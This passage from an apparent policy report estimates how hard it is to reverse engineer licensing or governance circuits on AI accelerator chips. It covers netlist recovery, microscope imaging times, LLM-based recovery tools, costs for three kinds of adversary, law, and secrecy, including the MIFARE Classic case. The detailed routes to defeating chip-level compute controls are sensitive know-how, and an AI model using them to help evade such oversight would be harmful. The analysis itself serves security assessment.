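Each t is a possible term, such as an input, its square, or the product of two inputs, and each c is a whole number that the software has to find. Setting every input to zero gives c₀. Varying one input at a time shows which terms depend on that input alone, and varying two together reveals products. In the invented block, the output is 0 for inputs (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 5), and 15 for (3, 5). These results suggest y = ab, but there are more than four billion possible pairs of inputs, so a solver has to prove that the guess holds for all of them. Multipliers are hard for general-purpose solvers, so the tool uses algebraic methods designed for arithmetic.

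The netlist also lacks the order of the bits in each number, but the analyst can work it out from the arithmetic circuits. In a counter, the lowest bit changes at every count, and each higher bit changes only when all the bits below it roll over. Once the analyst knows the order of the counter's bits, they can work out the order in any register that exchanges data with the counter. The comparator is easier to recognize because it has 256 identical gates, each checking one pair of bits, and a tree of gates that combines their outputs into one.

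### Why cryptography stands out

Cryptographic circuits contain a lot of this regular structure. Their registers are much longer than the 32- or 64-bit registers of an ordinary processor, and they repeat the same operations many times. SHA-256, a standard function that condenses a message before signing, runs the same round 64 times. Public standards also fix many of the constants.

Software can search for these features. *HAL* (2025) describes an open-source framework for netlist analysis that includes a tool called HAWKEYE. HAWKEYE scans a netlist for symmetric ciphers, which use the same key to encrypt and decrypt, and tries to identify the cipher from its S-boxes, or substitution tables. An analyst could also recognise the invented block by its constants. If the block reduces every product modulo a 256-bit prime from a published elliptic-curve standard, that standard describes most of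 the remaining arithmetic. A multiplier alone would be a poor clue on an AI chip, because the main arithmetic units contain thousands of them.

*Integrated Flow for Reverse Engineering of Nanoscale Technologies* (Lippmann, Werner and colleagues, 2019) describes recovering an elliptic-curve block from a physical chip. The block is the closest published analogue to a governance circuit. Most of the team worked at Infineon, and they were concerned about piracy and tampering in chips at 45 nm and below. They imaged the chip, generated a layout from the images, extracted the block's circuit and divided it into parts. A follow-up journal article, *Verification of physical designs using an integrated reverse engineering flow* (2020), covers identifying the block.

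The team had the original design file and measured how far the recovered layout differed from it. An adversary would have no original to check against. Finding and labelling the block also does not show how its control logic behaves. In a licensing circuit, the control logic matters more than the signature scheme, because a standard scheme is already public. The control logic determines when the circuit requests a licence and what happens if the check fails.

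### Why control logic is harder

The state machine in the invented block might have six stages: waiting, issuing a nonce, receiving a licence, multiplying, comparing, and loading the counter. Three flip-flops are enough to record the current stage. To find them, software looks for flip-flops that control other parts of the circuit, whose next value depends on their current one, and whose surrounding circuitry differs from that of their neighbours. It can then map the transitions by trying every combination of state and input, since three flip-flops have only eight possible states.

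The state machine loads the usage counter and changes stage when the counter reaches zero, so software that follows the feedback finds them in a single loop of 35 flip-flops. This makes analysis harder because the loop has 2^35, or about 34 billion, possible states. If a 256-bit register joins the loop, trying every state becomes impossible.

Control logic is also irregular, which makes errors from the imaging stage more harmful. If a broken wire affects one of the comparator's 256 identical gates, the analyst can see that it differs from the other 255 and correct it. The same error in the state machine produces a slightly different machine that may look just as plausible. Karadağ and colleagues found that nearly all the published algorithms assume a netlist without errors. Many researchers also test them on unusually tidy circuits, for example ones with the control logic in a small loop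 of its own.

In *Stealing Maggie's Secrets*, Klix, Albartus and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem with a small chip in the iPhone 7 that controls the phone's vibration, including the simulated click of the home button. The chip is an FPGA, a programmable chip that loads its circuit from a file when it starts up. Apple ships the file unencrypted with the phone's software, so the team could get a netlist without opening the phone or the chip. The netlist had 5,046 gates, and only 36 connections were missing an end, so it was far cleaner than a netlist from microscope images is likely to be.

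Even so, one feedback loop included more than 5,000 gates, almost the entire circuit. The available tools for finding control logic either couldn't read the netlist or relied on assumptions that didn't hold. The team sorted the control logic mostly by hand and often couldn't separate one state machine from another. They eventually assigned 83% of the gates to registers, arithmetic units and other structures.

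### From modules to an explanation

The team observed the circuit in operation to avoid having to analyze all of its control logic. They put a small adapter board between the chip and the phone, recorded the signals, and replayed them in a simulation of the netlist. They then had to explain only the states that occurred. Almost all the arithmetic went through four units that multiply and add. The team traced each unit's inputs back to their sources, derived a set of equations, and turned them into a short computer program whose outputs matched the recordings.

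In the invented block, a simulation would show the multiplier receiving every piece of one long number paired with every piece of another, 256 pairs in all. The circuit adds each product to a running total at the appropriate position:

A × B = the sum of aᵢ × bⱼ × 2^(16(i+j)), for i and j from 0 to 15

This is long multiplication, with 16-bit pieces instead of decimal digits. The analyst can now replace several hundred steps with one line, "multiply A by B", and look for the next pattern.

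An adversary may find it harder to record realistic inputs for a governance circuit than for the iPhone circuit, which filled a whole chip and received its inputs at the pins. A governance circuit inside a larger die exchanges signals with neighbouring circuits through buried wires, so the adversary would have to simulate those circuits or invent plausible inputs. A governance circuit on a separate chip, like the "guarantee processor" described earlier, would lack this protection.

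The last step is interpretation. The team gave their program to a signal-processing expert, who didn't need to know where it came from. The expert recognised standard filters and a motion controller, down to the exact coefficients. Someone studying a licensing circuit would need a cryptographer and some knowledge of the rest of the chip. Otherwise, they might know that the usage counter falls by one whenever a certain wire switches on, but not whether that happens once an hour or once every billion multiplications. A netlist also doesn't record what the designer intended. If the counter accepts a new value before the old one runs out, the designer might have meant to allow early renewals or might have made a mistake. Karadağ and colleagues found almost no research on this step, and the only proposed method is to consult an expert.

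### How long the analysis took

The iPhone study took months, largely because the team had to build their own tools. Once they had the tools, they repeated in days the step from registers and arithmetic to a working program, which had taken weeks the first time. They also got from netlist to explanation in a few days for a second, smaller design of about 1,000 gates. However, they knew in advance what that design was, and it was another signal-processing circuit, which suits their methods better than a processor does.

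Thomas and Nedospasov report that ARES, their own analysis software, cut the work from several months to a few days, but the few days cover only part of the project. They put preparation, imaging and checking at about two weeks. ARES then identified 22,000 gates within a week, and finding the instruction registers took about a day, compared with a month or more by hand. They didn't finish analyzing the encryption that protects the chip's memory, which is the part most like a governance circuit, and guessed that it would take at most another month. Outsiders can't check these figures because the software was proprietary and the researchers withheld the chip's name.

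Most of the field's results are hard to check. Of the 187 papers that Karadağ and colleagues surveyed, only 31 had published any code or data, and 18 came with working tools and testable results. They could reproduce seven of those 18, and the failures were mainly due to missing material such as the original test circuits. The low overall figure of seven in 187 is a reason to distrust precise claims about accuracy or speed, but it is weak evidence about what a well-funded laboratory can do with its own tools. The iPhone study is one of the seven, although three of its authors also worked on the survey.

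The survey also found no tool that automates netlist analysis from end to end. Existing programs make incompatible assumptions, many need manual tuning, and people have to check the intermediate results. But the survey's literature search ended in December 2025, and automation has improved a lot since then.

### Graph networks and language models

A graph neural network treats each gate as a point and each wire as a link. It starts with a few numbers describing each gate and repeatedly updates them using the numbers of neighbouring gates. After training on labelled examples, it can predict what kind of module a gate belongs to. Labelled netlists are scarce, and *Wrong Code, Right Structure* (2026) proposes making more from circuits designed by a language model, even if the circuits don't work properly. *RELIC-GNN* (2025) uses a graph network to find the flip-flops that hold a state machine's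 current state, and reports that the method can handle millions of gates. *ReVEAL* (2025) identifies which of several standard architectures a multiplier uses. These networks label parts of a circuit, but someone still has to work out how the parts behave together.

Language models can now do some of that. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu, 2026) describes LOCA, a system that uses them to turn anonymous netlists back into readable design code. LOCA divides the netlist into "cones", each containing all the gates that determine the next value of a group of related flip-flops. A separate AI agent rewrites each cone. For the invented usage counter, a good rewrite would take only a few lines that load the licensed amount if the signature check has just succeeded, and otherwise subtract one whenever the chip reports some use. A formal checker then either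 proves that the new code matches the gates or returns an example where they differ, and the agent can try again. Other agents combine and simplify the results, with a new proof at each step. If a rewrite fails, LOCA keeps the original gates, so a model's mistakes can make the final code longer but can't introduce errors.

Efe and colleagues counted a recovery as successful if the code provably matched the netlist and removed more than 60% of its basic logic operations, which excludes gate-by-gate copies. LOCA succeeded on 17 of 21 combinations of model and design, compared with six when a model received the whole netlist at once. With a low-cost model, the median run cost less than a dollar. The largest design the final version recovered had 4,909 gates, and it succeeded in one of four attempts. An earlier version recovered a 20,794-gate processor in one of two attempts.

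Many of the test designs were small controllers, the kind of circuit that had forced the iPhone team to work by hand. A design's structure mattered more than its size. Two models never recovered a 111-gate controller that two others recovered every time. LOCA also failed in all three attempts on a 3,375-gate core for DES, an old encryption standard. Its best answer was correct but removed only 39% of the operations, perhaps because the cipher's substitution tables, called S-boxes, look random and have no short description. This failure would hardly slow an adversary, who can recognise a standard cipher with a tool like HAWKEYE and use the language model only for the control logic.

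Some of these designs are public, so a model might have memorized them during training. To test this, Efe and colleagues changed the behaviour of a public design in four places. A model that saw the whole netlist recovered the original in four of five attempts but failed every attempt at the altered version. LOCA, using a cheaper model, recovered the altered version in all three attempts.

Reverse engineering can handle much larger circuits if they only do arithmetic. The system that Tang and colleagues built, in which a language model chooses the tests and revises the formulas, recovered all 30 netlists from a 2022 design contest, with proofs. Earlier methods had recovered 23 and 26. The largest netlist had 91,584 gates and computed a sum of 13 products. None of the circuits had memory, though, so the results apply to the invented block's multiplier and comparator but not to its counter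 or state machine.

In *HWRE-Bench*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese Academy of Sciences gave AI agents a circuit's layout file instead of its netlist. Claude Opus 5.5 received the layout of a circuit of about 1,900 gates that computes softmax, a function common in AI models. In under ten minutes, it extracted the netlist, found and fixed a mistake in its own extraction, and wrote design code that matched the original in more than 250,000 simulated clock cycles. The researchers also asked agents to find eight defects planted in a circuit of 2,072 cells. One agent passed in two of four valid runs from the layout and three of five from the netlist, too few runs to show a difference in reliability.

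Agents that failed this test had mostly missed behaviour that ordinary testing rarely triggers. A mistake in a licensing circuit would probably be of that kind, so an adversary who recovers readable code may still not find it. Refusals were a minor obstacle. A safety filter stopped GPT-6.1-sol in seven of 44 runs on the defect-finding tasks, apparently at random, and never stopped the DeepSeek model in the same study.

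All three teams started from clean files, whereas an adversary would start from a netlist with errors. LOCA proves only that its code matches the netlist it receives, so the proof would not catch a wrong wire in the netlist, and the code would reproduce it. Readable code might still help the analyst notice the error, for instance if a counter subtracts one correctly in every bit except the seventh. The invented block has around 4,000 gates, which is within the range these tools have handled. With a clean netlist, running the models would probably cost tens of dollars at most. Producing that netlist is now likely to take the adversary far more effort than turning it into code.

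## Estimating the time, cost and skill required

Recovering a circuit takes time to prepare samples, image them, and correct and interpret the results. Imaging time is the easiest to estimate because it is proportional to the area imaged. However, laboratories rarely publish their imaging times, and the most useful public timings come from a project with a purpose other than circuit recovery.

### The Bochum experiment

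*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a microscope could reveal hardware Trojans, which are hidden malicious changes to a chip's circuitry. Most of the team worked at Ruhr University and a Max Planck institute in Bochum, and Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office collaborated. Moos had earlier designed several chips for a doctorate and had them manufactured at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm, so the team had both the chips and their layout files.

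Nobody could alter the finished chips, so Moos altered the layout files, creating ten mismatches per chip. In four places, the altered file showed a filler cell, which only fills a gap in a row, where the real chip had a working cell. In six other places, it named the wrong working cell. An introductory slide from the team's talk reverses these two numbers, but the results table and the description of their published data, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, both give four and six. The rest of the team then searched 3.4 million cells for the 40 mismatches without knowing where they were.

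They needed only the bottom layer, which contains the cells. They removed the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the cells, and lined up the images with the layout file. Software looked for added cells by searching the filler positions for vias, which working cells have. It looked for replaced cells by comparing each cell with a reference image of the type named in the file.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
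|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells, including filler | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area imaged (mm²) | 2.089 | 1.848 | 1.052 | 0.962 |
| Imaging time (hours) | about 34 | about 23 | about 53 | about 36 |
| Hours per mm² | 16 | 12 | 50 | 37 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |

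The team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip, which also produced 360 of the 517 false alarms. The software took only two to five hours per chip. Dirt was a bigger problem, because a speck of dust or a hair could hide a whole row of cells on the 28 nm chip, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*.

The 40 nm chip took longer per square millimetre than the 28 nm chip, so the node alone doesn't determine the rate. Microscope settings matter at least as much, and a laboratory with better equipment might work much faster. Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, told COMPAMED, a medical technology trade fair, that a better microscope would cost millions of dollars.

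A better microscope might not have been enough to identify every cell. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, re-analysed the same images by comparing the positions of the vias in each cell. They averaged 50 examples of each cell type to remove noise, and missed none of the planted changes on any of the four chips. But they found five pairs of cells in the 28 nm library that have different functions and the same pattern of vias. The most similar pairs were mostly an inverter and a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged, or two gates with opposite outputs. Someone reconstructing a circuit from such images would need other evidence, such as the wiring inside the cell, to tell whether a signal is inverted.

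The experiment is evidence about the imaging an adversary would have to do, but little else, because the team already had the layout file, photographed only one layer, and did not have to trace any wires.

### From one layer to a whole chip

The 28 nm figures give a rate of 36 ÷ 0.962, or about 37 hours per square millimetre for one layer. If every layer takes equally long:

imaging time = area × number of layers × hours per mm² ÷ number of microscopes

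If an adversary has narrowed the search for a licensing circuit to 5 mm² of the die and needs to image ten layers, one microscope running day and night would take about 1,870 hours, or 78 days. Imaging a whole 400 mm² die would take about 17 years with one microscope, or two months with a hundred. The hundred microscopes would also need about a hundred prepared samples, because a die can be in only one microscope at a time.

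At the other extreme, the adversary may already know where the circuit is. The 45 nm module that Patel and colleagues took apart covered only 0.05 mm². Ten layers of that area would take 19 hours. The 10,000 gates in Petrie's licence-checking block would occupy even less space, under 0.01 mm² at the cell density of the Bochum chip.

The work required therefore depends heavily on the size of the search area, which a quick, rough first survey can reduce. Courbon's survey of cell shapes on a 45 nm chip took about five minutes per square millimetre. At that rate, an adversary could survey the 400 mm² die in about a day and a half, although the images would not show the wiring.

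The 78-day figure is probably too high for the imaging itself, because upper layers have larger features and need less detail. Scanning time depends on how long the beam stays on each pixel and on the pixel's width:

scanning time per mm² = time per pixel ÷ (pixel width)²

*A Real-World Metal-Layer SEM Image Dataset with Partial Labels* reports imaging at 3 microseconds per pixel, with pixels 14.65 nm wide. At those settings, a square millimetre contains 4.7 billion pixels and takes 3.9 hours to scan, or nearly five with a 10% overlap between images. With 5 nm pixels and the same overlap, it would take about 41 hours, close to the Bochum rate.

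The finest wires at 28 nm have a spacing of 90 nm, so about six pixels 14.65 nm wide would fit across it. That leaves little margin on the lowest metal layers but should be plenty for the higher ones. If four of the ten layers need the Bochum rate and the other six take five hours per square millimetre, the 5 mm² region takes 37 days instead of 78, and the whole die takes about eight years instead of 17.

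All these figures exclude failed preparation and analysts' time. They assume that the microscope never stops for maintenance and that no images need retaking.

### Multi-beam microscopes and RAVEN

A multi-beam microscope scans many small areas at once. Commercial versions have 61 or 91 beams. If each beam worked as fast as the single beam in Bochum, a 91-beam microscope would image ten layers of the 400 mm² die in about ten weeks, without needing the hundred prepared samples.

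The actual gain is likely to be smaller. The microscope still has to move the sample between exposures, and the surface has to be flat enough for all the beams to be in focus at the same time. These instruments also usually record the slower surface electrons, which are less suited to imaging metal layers. At 5 nm per pixel, images of the whole die would fill about 160 terabytes, which software would then have to stitch together and interpret.

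IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, tried to speed up the whole process through a programme called RAVEN (Rapid Analysis of Various Emerging Nanoelectronics), whose stated purpose was to check chips from the supply chain. It aimed to image every layer of one square centimetre of a 10 nm chip, with up to 13 metal layers, in less than 25 days. That is about 28 minutes per square millimetre per layer, roughly 80 times faster than the Bochum rate, on a chip with much smaller features.

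| Area, over ten layers | One microscope at the Bochum rate | At RAVEN's target rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 mm² (a small block, already located) | 19 hours | 14 minutes |
| 5 mm² (part of the die) | 78 days | 23 hours |
| 400 mm² (the whole die) | 17 years | 11 weeks |

The public results each cover part of this process, and none demonstrates all of it on a complete chip within 25 days. DiBattista and colleagues' IARPA-funded work on a 10 nm chip, for example, dealt mainly with delayering. Other groups have used X-rays. A tabletop X-ray system has reconstructed wires 160 nm wide, which would be fine enough only for the upper layers of a 28 nm chip. Finer X-ray images have required a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays.

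Measuring the errors also required research. In *Comparing Circuit Connectivity Between All-Metal GDS Layouts*, Harris, Larson and colleagues developed ways to compare a layout recovered under RAVEN with the original design. Standard design software counts a short circuit as one error even if it joins many wires, so they instead counted the wrong connections each short circuit caused. One of their programs couldn't hold a large layout in memory, so they worked on small patches. The largest patch in their tests had 22 layers and measured 30 by 78 micrometres, about one forty-thousandth of a square centimetre.

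None of this shows how far classified work got. A designer worried about states should assume that they can meet RAVEN's target on a 28 nm chip, whose features are much easier to image than those the programme aimed at. This assumption matters little for a small governance circuit, which takes less than a day to image anyway, but far more for copying the whole chip.

### Samples and people

For a small block, preparation is likely to take longer than imaging. Preparation, imaging and checking took about two weeks even for Thomas and Nedospasov, who were experienced. In Ruhr University Bochum's *How Idea Stealers Tick*, Becker says full reverse engineering uses up several dozen chips because so much can go wrong, and that it takes a lot of experience even to begin to get it right.

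Several dozen working AI accelerators would cost around a million dollars at $30,000 each. An adversary could use scrapped boards instead, because a burnt-out chip's layout is usually intact. If the governance circuit is on a separate security chip, each copy might cost only a few dollars.

People can learn the analysis more quickly than the laboratory work. Becker and the cognitive scientist Carina Wiesen taught university students hardware reverse engineering for six months, then gave them parts of a netlist to analyse. The students were about as fast as experts. They did not have to prepare a chip or analyse a full-sized design with errors in it, but the result suggests that a state could train netlist analysts in large numbers. Language models have since taken over some of the analysts' work.

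Correcting errors is where labour costs can explode. The Bochum team's 28 nm chip had about 1.5 million cells per square millimetre. Across all four chips, more than half the cells were apparently filler, so suppose that a square millimetre at 28 nm contains 750,000 gates, with three pieces of wire per gate. Gehrmann and colleagues' recognition software made errors in 0.72% of wires on familiar chips. If a person needs one minute to find and fix each error, the labour comes to:

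- under four hours for a block of 10,000 gates
- about nine months of one person's work for 5 mm²
- about 60 years of one person's work for a 400 mm² die.

At the same software's 5.53% error rate on unfamiliar chips, the last figure would be more than 450 years. The one-minute assumption is a guess, and automated checks could reduce it a lot. An adversary looking for a governance circuit would also correct only the promising parts of the 5 mm², while someone copying the whole die would have to correct everything.

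### What commercial laboratories sell

Commercial teardown firms regularly publish findings about the most advanced chips, but most of these are process analysis, which measures how a factory built the chip, including the spacing of its wires, the materials in each layer, and the density of its transistors. An analyst can get these measurements from a cross-section and images of a few small areas. Extracting a netlist requires a nearly perfect record of every wire in the region of interest, so process findings do not show that a firm has recovered the whole circuit.

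Hepp and colleagues interviewed 21 specialists, themselves included, about how severe an attack would be if the attacker first needed a particular result from reverse engineering. An attack that needs only an easy result is more exploitable, so it scores higher. On a scale from 0 to 1, attacks that need photographs of the die averaged 0.90, those that need process measurements 0.79, those that need a flat netlist 0.34, and those that need a complete understanding of the circuit's function 0.07. These scores are opinions about severity and can't be converted into dollars, but they put process analysis much closer to photographing the die than to recovering the circuit.

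The Canadian firm TechInsights is the best-known chip reverse-engineering company. In 2023, about a week after Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone went on sale, it identified the phone's main processor as a 7 nm-class chip made in China. That was very fast, but the work was process analysis. TechInsights also sells circuit diagrams and evidence for patent disputes, where a client usually cares about one function rather than the entire chip.

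SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, opened its own laboratory in June 2026. The lab first examined Huawei's Kirin 9030, a phone processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. James (2026), in *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A but lags 38%*, reports two of SemiAnalysis's measurements of the manufacturing process, which found that wires repeat every 32.5 nm and that transistor density is 38% below that of Intel's 18A process.

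The new laboratory is evidence that a private research firm can afford to examine chips far more advanced than 28 nm. The same firm couldn't necessarily recover a licensing circuit, which would require more imaging time, software to trace the wires, and people to correct the results. But the two tasks share microscopes and preparation tools, which Karadağ and colleagues describe as costing millions of dollars, so anyone who already runs a process analysis laboratory has paid for much of what they would need.

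An adversary might not have to buy equipment, because universities and commercial facilities rent out electron microscopes by the hour. At an assumed $100 an hour, imaging a small block would cost about $2,000, the 5 mm² region about $190,000, and the whole die about $15 million. Renting leaves invoices and witnesses, which an adversary evading export controls may want to avoid.

### What US and Chinese law allow

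Reverse engineering a chip is broadly legal in both the United States and China. The US Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 protects chip layouts for ten years, but it lets people reproduce a layout to teach, analyse or evaluate it, and use what they learn in their own original layouts. US federal trade secret law doesn't treat reverse engineering as an improper way to discover a secret.

China's 2001 regulations on integrated circuit layouts similarly give registered designs ten years of protection, but allow people to copy them for evaluation, analysis, research or teaching, and to create an original layout based on that analysis. In 2020 China's Supreme People's Court confirmed that reverse engineering a product doesn't infringe a trade secret if the person obtained the product through public channels. It is less clear whether a smuggled accelerator would qualify.

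Neither country allows anyone to manufacture a straight copy of a protected layout. Using a patented invention without permission can also infringe the patent, however the user learned about it. A sales contract may prohibit reverse engineering. In the United States, breaking the encryption on a chip's firmware can also violate copyright law, with exceptions for some security research and for making products work together. So an analyst may be free to photograph a governance circuit but still break the law by copying the chip or decrypting its software.

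Becker describes a balance between patent and copyright law on one side and trade and consumer protection law on the other. Companies mostly settle their disputes quietly, which is partly why few technical details become public. Export rules can also restrict reverse engineering tools. Karadağ and colleagues warn that the European Union could classify open-source software for reverse engineering chips as dual-use technology, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, and require approval before export.

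The law mainly affects firms with something to lose. It might deter a commercial laboratory from taking on a client who plainly wants to evade a licence, but it will hardly deter a state programme. Once someone has lawfully reverse engineered a governance circuit, its designer can't rely on a trade secret claim to stop the design from spreading.

### Estimates for three kinds of adversary

The table below gives rough estimates for a 28 nm chip. They cover the time to recover a netlist and understand the relevant part of it, including repeated attempts at preparation, but not the time to find a flaw in the circuit or extract a key. They assume that each group already has access to suitable equipment and some experience at this node.

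| | University group | Commercial laboratory | State programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | One shared microscope, basic preparation tools | Five to ten microscopes, dedicated preparation tools | Dozens of microscopes or several multi-beam instruments |
| Staff | 3–5 people | 5–20 specialists | 50–100 people or more |
| Small block, already located | 3–9 months, $100,000–400,000 | 1–2 months, $50,000–200,000 | 2–6 weeks |
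| 5 mm² region | 6–18 months, $300,000–1 million | 2–6 months, $300,000–600,000 | 1–3 months |
| Whole 400 mm² die | Unrealistic | 1–4 years, $15–40 million | 6–18 months, tens of millions of dollars |

The costs exclude buying the equipment and are based on $100 per hour of microscope time and $100,000–150,000 a year for each specialist. Money is unlikely to limit the state on the two smaller tasks. A group starting without a laboratory would need a few million dollars more, and another year or more to buy equipment and learn to use it.

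For a university group, the estimate depends most on how many sample preparations fail. Imaging a small block takes less than a day, but a group that needs ten attempts to get one clean set of layers could spend most of a year on those attempts. A group that had already worked on a chip from the same factory might finish in weeks.

A commercial laboratory's estimate depends mainly on the area it has to image. Public documentation showing where the governance circuit is, or a recognisable landmark on the die, could cut the job from several months to several weeks. Spreading the circuit across the die would make the job longer.

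The error rate of the recognition software matters most for a state copying the whole die. More microscopes can shorten the imaging to a couple of months, but if the error rate rose from 0.72% to 5.53%, correction would take about 400 more person-years under the assumptions above. A state that targets only a small governance circuit faces no comparable obstacle, and the time it needs depends mostly on how soon it gets the first good sample.

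## How much protection a secret design gives

By the estimates above, a capable group would need between two weeks and nine months to recover a small governance circuit from a 28 nm chip. Until then, the circuit has whatever protection secrecy provides. Cryptographers have argued since the nineteenth century about how much that is. Most think a designer shouldn't count on it, which is a weaker claim than saying it is worth nothing.

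### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published *La cryptographie militaire*, a survey of military ciphers that listed six requirements for a good system. The second, now famous, is that the system must not require secrecy and must do no harm if it falls into enemy hands. The third is, among other things, that the correspondents must be able to change the key whenever they like.

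With these two requirements, Kerckhoffs put all the secrecy in the key, which an army can replace in minutes. An army can expect to lose a cipher machine or a manual sooner or later, and replacing the whole system takes months or years.

Kerckhoffs's principle requires a designer to assume that the enemy knows the system, but it doesn't require the designer to publish it. A chip company can follow the principle and still keep its layout files secret. The US National Security Agency uses some unpublished ciphers of its own, presumably designed to stay secure even if an enemy captures the equipment. The principle rules out security through obscurity, where a system is safe only as long as the adversary doesn't know how it works.

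### The argument against relying on secrecy

Applied to a governance circuit, the argument has four premises:

1. Every copy of the chip has the same design.
2. Adversaries can get copies.
3. One successful analysis serves for all of them.
4. Nobody can take the result back.

If these are all true, the design stays secret until the first capable adversary finishes reverse engineering it, and then every chip in the field loses its protection at once. How true they are depends on the chip and on who has it.

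Every copy has the same design because the factory prints them all from the same masks. A new set of masks at 28 nm costs more than a million dollars, so a maker can't give each chip its own circuit. The maker can change the circuit between generations, and an adversary would then have to repeat much of the work. It can also put part of the design in firmware or programmable logic, which is easier to vary, but then it has to protect the file that contains that part. Apple left such a file unencrypted, which is how Klix and colleagues got their netlist without opening a phone.

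Getting copies is easy if the chip is on open sale. Export controls make it harder but don't prevent it, as smuggling shows. The assumption that an attacker can get copies is weakest when a chip goes only to a few known data centres. One of the mechanisms Ansari reviews is a registry that tracks each chip from the factory to its destruction. An owner who used up several dozen chips in a laboratory would have to account for them. The registry would also need to cover broken chips, since those are the obvious ones to take apart.

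An adversary may not need a copy of the chip, because the layout file passes through the design firm, its contractors and the factory, and anyone with access can leak it. The RC4 cipher, a trade secret since 1987, appeared on an internet mailing list in 1994.

Reusing one analysis for every copy of a chip mainly lowers the attacker's cost per chip. Thomas and Nedospasov point out that attackers can spread the cost of an analysis over many devices. If a commercial laboratory charged $200,000 to recover a small block, an owner of 10,000 smuggled accelerators, each worth perhaps $30,000, would pay $20 per chip. But the analysis doesn't reveal keys that differ from chip to chip, and it helps only the people who have it. A state laboratory has good reason to keep quiet, because publishing would prompt the maker to change the design. One state might therefore know the circuit while everyone else,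 including the regulator, believes it is still secret.

The result of reverse engineering is very hard to undo. A maker can often patch software within days, but fixing a fault in the silicon generally requires a new version of the chip, and existing chips stay in use until somebody replaces them.

The argument also depends on the often unstated premise that knowing the design helps an attacker. It may not help much if the licensing circuit is sound, because the regulator still holds the only signing key. The four premises show that the design will probably become known eventually, but not that this would do much damage. Past cases in which secret designs became public help in judging the damage.

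### The MIFARE Classic card

The best-known case is the MIFARE Classic, a contactless card used for transport tickets in many cities and for door passes in many offices. Its maker, NXP, formerly part of Philips, had sold more than a billion of them. The card and the reader proved their identity to each other with a cipher called Crypto-1, which NXP kept secret for 14 years.

Two researchers at the University of Virginia and two members of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, recovered an RFID tag's secret cipher from the silicon. *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag* (Nohl, Evans et al., 2008) describes how they did it with fairly ordinary equipment. The chip measured about one square millimetre and had six layers, with features large enough to see under an optical microscope. The team dissolved the plastic cards, polished through the chip's layers, photographed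 each one and joined the photographs with free panorama software. They couldn't keep the chip perfectly level, so they pieced each layer together from several sets of pictures.

The chip had several thousand gates but only about 70 types of gate. Once the team had marked one example of a type, their software found the rest, and it covered the whole chip in under ten minutes. They then looked for the cipher instead of tracing the whole circuit. A cipher with a 48-bit key would need a 48-bit register and a number of XOR gates, which output 1 when their two inputs differ. The team found both in one corner, next to a circuit with an output and no input, which looked like a random number generator.

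The team traced the wires between these gates largely by hand. They caught their mistakes by checking the work twice and by testing for statistical properties that a cipher should have. They never reconstructed the control logic. To find out how the key and the card's serial number entered the cipher, they changed both a few bits at a time and watched which combinations a genuine reader accepted. The cryptography used only about 400 gates, and the maker had not disguised it.

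The design was weak in several ways. Once the team knew the cipher, it tried all of the roughly 280 trillion possible 48-bit keys in under 50 minutes on 64 programmable chips. The random number generator, a 16-bit shift register, was even weaker. It produced only 65,535 different values, ran through all of them in 0.6 seconds, and restarted from the same point whenever the card powered up. By controlling the timing, the team could make the card produce the same "random" number every time. A licensing circuit with that fault might accept one recorded licence indefinitely.

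The cipher also combined the key with the serial number so simply that an attacker could prepare one large table in advance and use it to find any card's key in minutes.

### What followed, and what caused the damage

Nohl and Plötz announced the first results on 28 December 2007. *Mifare Cipher Exposed* (UVA Security Research Group, 2008) reports that the Dutch government was already reconsidering its plan to use the card for a national transport ticket. In the months after the announcement, a group at Radboud University in the Netherlands worked out the full cipher from the signals between cards and readers, without opening a chip. According to Radboud University's *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic*, the group relied on a home-made card emulator called Ghost and was also helped by the December talk.

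NXP went to court to stop Radboud from publishing. In July 2008 a Dutch judge refused to block publication, partly reasoning that any damage would come from selling a flawed chip rather than from an article about it. London began issuing travel cards with a stronger chip around the end of 2009, two years after the announcement. The Netherlands went ahead with the old chip and started replacing it in 2011.

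The judge's view is a little too simple, because secrecy had protected the card. Without the cipher, nobody could test a guessed key, and Nohl and colleagues say the card's practical security had rested mainly on the belief that the cipher was secret. Attacks then improved quickly. Slides from a talk by Nohl (2008) list an attack that took 30 seconds on an ordinary PC and would have worked even if the random numbers had been good. Publication allowed many people to clone a card that few could clone before.

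But the same publication would not have weakened a card with a sound cipher. NXP already sold cards that used triple DES, a public standard, and they cost at least twice as much as the Classic's €0.50. The cheaper design could pass as adequate because it was secret. An outside reviewer would have objected to the key length at once, since in 1998 a purpose-built machine had searched all the keys of a 56-bit cipher. Some of the faults didn't save money. Restarting the random number generator took extra circuitry and made the numbers worse, and Nohl and colleagues estimate that a 64-bit cipher with better random numbers would have fitted in the same space.

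The disclosure triggered the damage, but the design determined how much damage followed. Keeping the design secret had kept away the people who might have improved it.

### Later cases

Chip makers also rely on secrecy to protect hidden functions such as test modes, which factories use to find manufacturing defects. Most ordinary chips still contain these modes when they reach the customer. In *Breaking Integrated Circuit Device Security through Test Mode Silicon Reverse Engineering*, Kammerstetter, Muellner and colleagues (2014) studied an authentication chip from a games console. By reverse engineering a limited part of the silicon, they found its secret test mode, got past the maker's attempts to disguise it, and rebuilt the secret authentication algorithm on a programmable chip.

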